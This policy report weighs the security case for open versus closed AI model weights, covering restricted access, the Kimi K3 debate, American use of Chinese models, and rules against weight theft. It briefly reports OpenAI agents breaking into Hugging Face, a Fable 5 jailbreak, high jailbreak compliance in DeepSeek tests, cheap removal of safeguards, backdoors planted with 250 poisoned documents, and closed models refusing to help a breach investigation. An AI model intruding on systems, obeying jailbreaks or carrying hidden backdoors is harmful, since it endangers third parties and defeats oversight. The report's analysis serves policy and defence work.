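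Under this arrangement, researchers can run only the experiments that the developer has built a function for, and nobody can repeat their results if the developer retires the model. A customer has to send its data out and keep a connection open, and safeguards may block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the company investigate, so it used open-weight ones, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Deeper access also helps imitators, since a student model learns more from a list of probabilities than from the answer alone.

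**Supervised work on the developer's machines** gives researchers more. They could run their own code on the weights in a closed environment and take out only results that the developer's staff had checked. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered something like this. The developer would have to pay for the computers and supervisors, so it would probably admit few people. It would also choose them and could read their findings first, which is awkward for a researcher trying to show that the model is unsafe. Supervised work also brings outsiders close to where the developer keeps its best models, and The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic admitted in August that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders. This option doesn't help a company that needs a model in its own building.

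**Encrypted hosting** is the only alternative that would put a working model on someone else's premises. The developer sends encrypted weights to the host. A chip on the host's machine sets aside a protected area, measures the program running there and signs the result with a secret key that the chip's maker built in. The developer's server checks the signature against a list of approved chips and programs, and only then sends the key to decrypt the weights. The host supplies power and cooling but never sees the weights in readable form.

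*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind from the company OPAQUE, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked hardware protection for weights in use as the fourth most important area of work and a tamper-proof module for weights as the eighth, which suggests that much remains to be done. The critic of Anthropic's hosts noted that most of the measures Anthropic recommends against physical attack were not yet standard in data centres.

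Even hardware that perfectly hid the weights from its owner would give researchers little, because the owner's scientists could not see the weights either. A customer could keep its data on site, but it would need approved chips and could retrain the model only in ways the developer's program allowed. If the machine needed a new key every month, the developer could end the arrangement by withholding one. A site with no outside connection would need another way to receive keys.

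In a **staged release**, a developer starts with a small group and widens it as evidence comes in, or publishes a small version of a model before a large one. Özcan and colleagues propose that each step towards openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Staging suits dangers that diminish with time, such as a list of software flaws that companies can fix in the meantime. But it makes research less independent, since early claims about the model come from people the developer picked, and customers outside the first group have to wait while their competitors use it. If the first group receives files, as Mistral's customers did, one employee can leak them to everybody before the later stages. A staged release is much easier to control if the early stages run through an API and the developer releases the file last.

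If leaking a model would be dangerous, most researchers and evaluators could use it through an API or on the developer's machines. A few large hosts need their own copies, and so does a government that wants to use the model on a classified network. Hospitals, banks and foreign ministries that can't send their data out are in the weakest position. Until encrypted hosting works on ordinary chips, they have to use a published model or persuade a developer to trust their staff with a copy.

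## What does withholding weights cost, including in security?

Most people who want a model's weights would do no harm with them. If the developer keeps the weights private, these people have to pay for access, send their data to another company or use a weaker model. Supporters of open models also argue that withholding weights makes everyone less safe. If they are right about the most capable models, the security case for withholding those weights mostly fails.

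### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that Kimi K3 ranked third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed.

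*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement posted as Microsoft's, argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of weights they release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure". It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

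Dario Amodei replied on 27 July for Anthropic, which had not signed. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights the same day, according to the Jamestown Foundation, so the argument had begun before anyone could download the model. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

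Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will build better models than America's. He wrote that publication is irrelevant to that, since the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights may make such misuse more likely, because developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them. He wants tighter limits on chip sales and distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

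Amodei and the signatories disagree less than their quarrel suggested. Neither side wants a ban, and both accept that developers can't take back published weights. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and about when to intervene. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a closed model, which the developer can restrict as soon as harm appears, but it makes little sense for published weights that could help someone cause a disaster, because the developer can't restrict them afterward.

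Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers run open ones. DoorDash, the food delivery company, signed the letter and uses Chinese models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mostly sell closed models, but signing did not oblige them to publish anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* relays a claim that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights. Anthropic sells closed models too, and White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei rejected such a ban, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, though limits on chips and distillation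 would also hurt its Chinese competitors.

### Defenders with their own copy

Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July 2026 break-in, which gives supporters of open models a good example. The staff finished the investigation with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the free-market Manhattan Institute. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, so using OpenAI's models for the analysis would have meant sending the evidence to the company responsible.

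Hugging Face needed a model that it could run itself and that would not refuse its requests. GLM-5.2 was enough, though CAISI put it about six months behind the leading American models. Closed developers can meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But that helps only organisations approved before the attack, and they still have to send their data outside their own systems.

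Attackers use open models as well. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These two cases show that both attackers and defenders find open models useful, even when the models are somewhat behind the best.

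With the strongest models, timing probably favours the attacker. If both sides get the same model on the same day and find the same flaw, the attacker can use it at once, while the software maker has to write a fix and every customer has to install it. A developer can give defenders the advantage by letting them use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners therefore had a lead of about five months, in which the makers of Firefox fixed unusually many bugs.

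Restricting access hurt defenders whom Anthropic hadn't selected, because they got a comparable tool in September, at the same time as the attackers. Anthropic could have reduced this harm by giving more defenders access over a network, which would have been safer than publishing the weights.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Their own example is a lag of five months, which is within the range of four to seven months that AISI had already measured.

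Amodei thinks the imbalance could be much worse in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Giving the defenders the same model would not close that gap. This is a prediction, and he says that tests should settle it, but they should be done before the model is published. The worry doesn't apply to models too weak to help with such an attack.

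Small defenders would also struggle to run the strongest open models. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and needs twenty chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, or three eight-chip servers. A large bank could buy those servers, but a small town's water company would have to rent the model from a host or use a smaller model.

### What inspection can find

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where volunteers can find faults by reading the code and write repairs for users to install. Nobody can read trillions of weights like code, so testers look for faults mainly by watching how a model behaves. If they find a dangerous behaviour, people who want it won't install the repair. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rejects the comparison because users can remove a model's guardrails with minimal effort and nobody can recall the model.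 The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Outsiders have still learned a lot from testing open models. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. Testers could run experiments like these on a closed model through its API, but having the weights also lets them keep a fixed copy, retrain it and study its internal workings, and the developer can't stop them.

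Even people who have the weights can't rule out a hidden back door. Anthropic and AISI found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant one in a language model. The Manhattan Institute calls it challenging, if not impossible, to verify that a model has none, but adds that there is no public evidence of a state-planted back door in a Chinese model. So inspection is less reliable than the comparison with software suggests, whether the model is weak or strong.

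Some defences of open models confuse the user's safety with the safety of other people. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. CAISI's tests support this in one respect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions turn an AI agent against its user, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. This is evidence that an open model can be safe for its user, but it doesn't show whether other people are safe from the user, who can retrain the model to do harm.

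The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the idea that open models are inherently dangerous misguided and thinks government restrictions are a greater risk to innovation and liberty. This is right for models that can do little harm. For the most capable ones, Cato doesn't address the most important difference, which is that the developer of a closed model can cut off a dangerous user. Cato's example of the attack on Hugging Face is a good one, although Cato wrongly blames Claude for the attack. Cato also cites a January 2026 study that put open models at more than 90 percent of closed models' performance. That makes open models more useful, but it also means fewer of them are too weak to do harm.

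### One provider's breach, and a few large targets

An organisation that runs its own model doesn't have to trust a provider with its data. Storm-0558 used a single stolen Microsoft key to read the mail of 22 organisations, and a break-in at a closed AI company could similarly expose many customers' requests. The in-house model doesn't have to be the best available. A hospital can summarise patient records with a competent model that can't find new flaws in encryption.

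Many users of open models rent them from a host. HD Moore's planted passwords leaked from such hosts, so these users have only exchanged one provider for another. Users who run their own models depend on their staff's skill. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes DoorDash on its precautions, which include treating all model output as untrusted and checking model files for tampering. A small firm may have nobody who can take these precautions.

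The letter's "single points of failure" are a separate problem. If most of the economy uses three closed models, an outage or break-in at one company affects very many people at once. Open models reduce this risk, and mid-level ones are good enough for most of the work. Open models also limit a few companies' power to decide who may use AI.

Having only a few developers may, however, make theft of weights less likely, because a state that wants a leading model needs to steal only one. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. State hackers would probably concentrate on the three and raise the risk for each, but three rich companies can also afford defences that ten smaller ones can't.

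Releasing weights doesn't remove these targets either, because a developer that publishes last year's model still has this year's on its servers, and a spy wants the newer one.

### How much America relies on Chinese models

Supporters of open release also argue that when American developers withhold weights, users turn to Chinese models. The House committees' report, published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation, is the most detailed official account of that shift. The committees compare the shift to the way small American phone companies kept buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

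Much of the evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models. Fortune (2026) reported a different measure in August, from the payments company Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI.

| What somebody counted | Period | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in American requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Uren |
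| All tokens on OpenRouter | April 2026 | Over 45% a week went to Chinese companies' models | Manhattan Institute |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% were of Chinese models, 36.5% of American ones | Manhattan Institute |
| Ramp's AI-buying customers | July 2026 | 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models | Fortune |

The figures look contradictory partly because open models are so cheap. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If 60 percent of tokens went to models at a thirtieth of the price, those models would receive only about 5 percent of the money. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service for shopping around, so they probably favor cheap models more than most companies do. But neither OpenRouter nor Ramp can see what a company does with a model it has downloaded, and the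 committees warn that spending data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. American businesses clearly use these models a lot, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The committees examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These cases show why companies choose Chinese models, but not how common the choice is. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often treat such examples as representative when they judge China's progress.

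According to Yeni Şafak, the committees did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because it used Chinese models. Uren finds the public report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks, though its classified annex may contain more. The South Korean break-ins did real harm, but in those an attacker used an open model, and keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not have prevented them.

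The Huawei comparison also overstates how hard it would be to leave Chinese models. The committees say that replacing a model can take months, while replacing the phone equipment took years. Cursor, Anysphere's coding product, has told them it will explore moving away from Chinese models, according to Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026). The comparison works better where a company may not know which model is inside a product it buys.

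### Would American weights win the users back?

The committees think the United States lacks an open-weight model that matches China's on price and performance, and they want a national effort to build one. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly argues that fear of open models is causing the United States to lose ground to China. The companies in the committees' study chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. An American open model could compete on all of these, and because any host could offer it, competition would keep its price low.

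This argument justifies publishing American models about as good as the best Chinese open ones. Attackers can already download the Chinese models, so publishing a comparable one adds little security risk. But K3 is already close to the leading closed models, so an American model that matched it would also be strong. Two models with the same general score can also differ in how well they answer questions about viruses. A developer could match K3 at coding and customer service without matching it at everything else.

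If an American company published a model much better than the Chinese ones, everyone would gain the added capability, including groups that could never steal weights. Chinese companies could then build on the American model and publish a better one. Developers in each country could justify every release by citing the other country's last one. The argument about Chinese competition therefore supports matching the models already published, but gives no reason to publish the best withheld ones.

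Chinese companies may also stop publishing weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, described draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from open weights. Graham Webster accepts that the pressure and uncertainty are real, but notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models.

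If Beijing does stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, American companies could keep using those they have downloaded but would get no new ones, so they would need American open models more. But withholding the best American models would also do more for security, because criminals and small groups would no longer get a Chinese equivalent within months.

### Releases on a schedule

The leading American developers want an antitrust safe harbour that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any developer using it should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be better than Chinese open-weight models, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. The institute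 thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow.

The proposal separates models that are safe to publish from those that aren't, and cooperation against theft could make the withheld models harder to steal. It would also let businesses plan around American open releases, which now arrive at unpredictable times.

But the schedule would put evaluators under pressure to pass a model that thousands of companies were already expecting. A mistaken release couldn't be undone, so evaluators would need to test the model after removing its safeguards and retraining it for dangerous work, as an attacker would. They would still have to guess what people could do with it using tools that don't exist yet.

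Evaluators would also have to decide what to compare the model with. If they asked only whether it could help a hacker, they would reject many models no more dangerous than Zhipu's latest, which anyone can already download. But comparing it only with Zhipu's latest would lead them to approve a more dangerous American model each time a Chinese company published a more dangerous one. Sensible evaluators would compare most abilities with those of published models but reject any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, even if a published Chinese model could too.

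## What rules apply to releasing or guarding weights, and which address theft?

No general American law requires AI companies to protect their model weights from foreign spies. A 2025 export rule came closest, but the government repealed it in November 2026 without having enforced it. European law does require security, but it largely lets developers decide whether they must defend against states. The other rules punish thieves or require developers to describe their security publicly.

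| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a developer | Protection against states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on closed weights (January 2025) | Repealed, never enforced | A licence before weights go abroad; security conditions for copies there | Partly, for copies abroad |
| Economic Espionage Act (1996) | In force | Reasonable secrecy measures, if it wants the law's protection | No |
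| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Adequate security; a report to regulators after a serious breach | Only if the developer expects state attacks |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publication of its security practices, which it must then follow | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | No, mainly disclosure |

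### Publishing weights

A developer in the United States needs no permission to publish weights. American export rules have long exempted published information, because requiring a licence to send abroad what anyone there can already download would achieve nothing. Congress could instead require a licence before publication, but that would be a much bigger step, since the First Amendment protects speech and courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission to speak.

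Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights poorly because people can't read them as they read source code, although interpretability researchers do learn from them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government that wanted to license dangerous models would probably rely on *Corley*.

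The usual protections would also limit how such a licence worked. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and let a court rule promptly. An office licensing weights under those rules might have a few weeks to decide, while thorough tests of a new model could take months.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would not hinder hackers or recruited insiders, who are after weights that the developer has kept private. It would do little about foreign developers either. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. That depends on whom the ban covers. A ban on publication by American companies would probably hold, because the few that can train a leading model are rich and easy to find. A ban on using foreign weights would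 work on large companies, whose lawyers would insist on obeying it, but not on criminals, who can download the weights from a torrent, as people did with LLaMA.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because anyone who has the weights still needs hardware to run them.

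### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first American export control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the list of controlled goods, as entry 4E091. The rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 friendly places such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Bureau would have denied other applications by default. The control also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

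The Bureau gave theft as one of its main reasons. It wrote that sending advanced models abroad, even to vetted recipients in allied countries, raises the risk of theft or diversion, and that stolen weights can go anywhere in the world instantaneously. The claim about speed is exaggerated, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The Bureau wanted developers to store their best weights abroad only under strict security conditions.

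The rule would have reduced the number of poorly guarded copies, and with it the risk of theft, since each extra recipient gives a thief another target. But a state can also steal a copy in California, and the rule created no security duty for weights kept in the United States. It also set no new limits on API access, so it would not have stopped distillation.

Published weights were exempt. The Bureau called this its general practice and cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency. That report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. Just Security suggests that the exemption was also a political response to the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that open-model developers opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024.

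Under the exemption, a company could have posted its weights online without a licence, even though it would have needed one to give them to a single bank in Brazil. The Bureau could tolerate this because companies that sell access to their models rarely publish their best ones. But the rule protected a model only as long as its owner wanted to keep it closed.

Open models published by others could also weaken the control. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, 4E091 did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as open models grew. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American developers would not have needed a licence to export closed models trained with fewer operations.

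A rising threshold makes sense because withholding a model achieves little once an equally good one is public. But the number of training operations is a poor measure of a model's ability, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A newer model trained with fewer operations than the threshold could be just as useful to a thief, but the rule would not cover it.

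### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But it did not repeal the text, so the regulations still required licences for weights for another year and a half, although nobody enforced the requirement. During that time, an administration could have begun enforcing it without writing a new rule. National Law Review reports that GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Bureau should have submitted to Congress.

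The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, finally repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removes both 4E091 and the control on weights trained abroad. The United States therefore has no general export control on weights, but some conditions on chip sales still cover them. Since January 2026, cloud companies that receive certain Nvidia chips in China have had to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

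The November rule mainly restricts the renting of computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units on the Bureau's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which could hold about 95 copies of a one-terabyte model. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from using data centres in Malaysia to serve a stolen model to millions of people, but an intelligence service that needs one copy can run it on one server in its own country.

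The rule does more about foreign developers that publish their own weights, because Alibaba and others train models in South-East Asian data centres, but how much more depends partly on the courts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the power to regulate this. Congress has not passed the bill. A data centre that challenged the rule could cite the Bureau's support for the bill as evidence that the Bureau lacked the power.

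### The letters of June 2026

The government can also restrict one company's model by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let selected partners and foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

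Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was widely available from other models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, relays a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report rests on one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

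Lawyers found the letter more surprising than the 2025 rule. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

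A letter of this kind can halt use of a dangerous model within hours, probably faster than any published rule could. But it restricts customers, so a state that already had the weights could have kept using them after Anthropic's paying customers lost access. It might slow distillation, although Chinese distillers already used fake accounts. It also did not bind other developers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day for anyone to download.

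The letter did cover insiders, but on the basis of nationality. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted new technologies from this rule because of its effect on American business. The exemption also made sense for security, because nationality doesn't reliably predict who will steal.

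### Security duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and leaks among the dangers. The requirement applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

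Most leading developers plan to show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer must set a "security goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop, which must include outsiders who don't work for states, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must then take measures to meet that goal. The code lists many, including a register of every place where weights are stored, encryption, background checks on people who can read or change the weights, and outside security reviews. A developer can choose others that achieve the same thing.

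A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final code dropped that level but kept roughly the same list of attackers. The only wording that could cover states is "other expected threat actors". A regulator could argue that any leading developer should expect states to try, particularly one that has publicly admitted it could not stop them. But the code doesn't require a developer to be able to defeat every attacker it expects immediately, and the Commission would have to decide what "adequate" means while no company has reached SL5.

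The duty ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This second exemption resembles the American rule's rising threshold, but it compares capabilities instead of training operations. Capability is a better test of what a thief would gain, though two developers could easily disagree about which model is more capable.

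A developer that has signed the code must also report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. No other rule covered here requires this as clearly. If developers obey, regulators will hear of thefts that the public doesn't, and the lack of public reports will be weaker evidence of what governments know. The requirement helps only with thefts that the developer notices.

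### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

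SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could write that it does not try to stop foreign intelligence services and still comply fully, as long as it did the rest of what it had promised. But a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so outsiders can see if it weakens its commitments. Anthropic's 2025 footnote about sophisticated insiders became controversial because outsiders could compare two published policies, and SB 53 makes that comparison possible for every large developer.

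Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government that stole a model and quietly used it for espionage would cause no injury that California could detect, so the thefts that matter most here are the least likely to require a report.

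New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required companies to report theft of weights whenever it showed an increased risk of mass harm, even if no one had been harmed. The state has since amended the Act to follow California's text closely, though companies must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both states' fines are small for these companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU's, at 3 percent of annual sales, would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

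### Punishing the thief

The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Private weights almost certainly qualify as trade secrets. They stop qualifying once the developer publishes them, so downloading an open model is not theft under the Act.

The Act protects only owners who have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, which gives companies a reason to have some security. The standard is low compared with SL4, and Ding was able to take Google's secrets even though Google met it.

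The law can deter a recruited insider who lives in the United States, although Ding's sentence of less than a year weakens the deterrent. A conviction may discourage the next thief, but it comes after the theft, and the state keeps the weights. Prosecutors who want the longer sentence have to prove that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government, and they failed to do so with Ding.

Hackers who stay in their own country run little risk of being tried abroad. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into companies, and none has stood trial. Prosecutors have had more success when an officer travelled. Yanjun Xu, of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to recruit an engineer at the jet-engine maker GE Aviation. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, and Belgium arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer. An American court later sentenced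 Xu to 20 years.

A foreign developer that publishes a model it trained itself has not broken the Act. If it distilled an American model through fake accounts, prosecutors might try fraud or computer-crime charges, but whether distillation itself is illegal remains unsettled.

### What the proposals would change

Most proposals deal with one or two of the three routes. The table includes existing limits on chips and rented computing, which Anthropic and others want to tighten.

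| Proposal | State hacker | Recruited insider | Foreign developer that publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or ban for publishing | No effect | No effect | None, outside the country that passes it |
| Testing before release | No direct effect | No direct effect | Only if its own government takes part |
| Power to block training | Nothing new to steal while the block lasts | The same | None; it gains time to catch up |
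| Required security level | Strong at SL4 or above | Strong, if it includes vetting and joint approval | None |
| Threat intelligence | Useful warning | Useful warning | Little |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Limits how widely the thief can use the model | The same | Slows its next model |

Testing AI models before release is now voluntary in the United States. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Mondaq reports that one developer showed officials a new model that month, then released it first to a small group. Dario Amodei wants compulsory tests, which could stop a developer from publishing weights that would help someone make a biological weapon.

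But testing a model doesn't protect its weights from theft. If a model failed, its developer would still have the weights, and everybody would know they were worth stealing. Requiring tests without also requiring security could therefore help spies identify the most dangerous models.

In his essay of November 2026, Amodei also proposed giving government the power to block the training or deployment of dangerous models. Blocking deployment prevents distillation but leaves the weights on the developer's servers, where a spy can still reach them. Blocking training means there are no weights to steal, so a regulator could refuse to let a run begin until inspectors had approved where the weights would be stored. Anthropic is imposing something similar on itself with its six-week delay.

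Blocking training until an inspection does more harm when the developer's lead is short. If an American developer is six months ahead and waits two months for an inspection, its foreign rival may be only four months behind when training starts. The same wait matters less to a developer with a twelve-month lead. The block does more good if the inspection would greatly lower the chance of theft, and none if the company was already secure.

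The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model on the European market or withdraw it. That is a real sanction for a model offered through an API, but it comes too late to remove copies of published weights.

**Required security levels.** A law could require developers of the most capable models to reach one of RAND's security levels by a fixed date. SL3 would demand little more than OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have, and it isn't meant to stop states. SL5 is not yet possible, so requiring it now would amount to a ban on training. SL4, with a few years to prepare and independent inspectors, would address routine state hacking without requiring measures that aren't available. It would also remove one reason for developers to delay, since their American rivals would have to meet the same standard.

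The Pentagon may require its suppliers to protect weights before any wider law does. The defence authorisation act for 2026 orders it to write security standards for the AI that contractors build or host for it, including protection of weights against theft. Those standards could become a model for such a law, but they would bind only companies that want defence contracts.

A legislature would also have to rewrite RAND's loosely worded security levels before putting them in a statute. A company facing a fine would want to know exactly which measures it had to take, but a fixed list would soon be out of date. The EU combines a general duty with a list of measures that developers can replace with equivalents, which handles this problem better than a list alone.

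The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies and government would share information about threats to AI systems. Sharing costs little, doesn't slow researchers, and can help against both hackers and people recruiting insiders. But an agency will sometimes withhold information to protect a source, and a company needs staff with security clearances to receive what the agency does share. A warning also doesn't help a company that lacks the defences to act on it, so sharing works best alongside a required security level.

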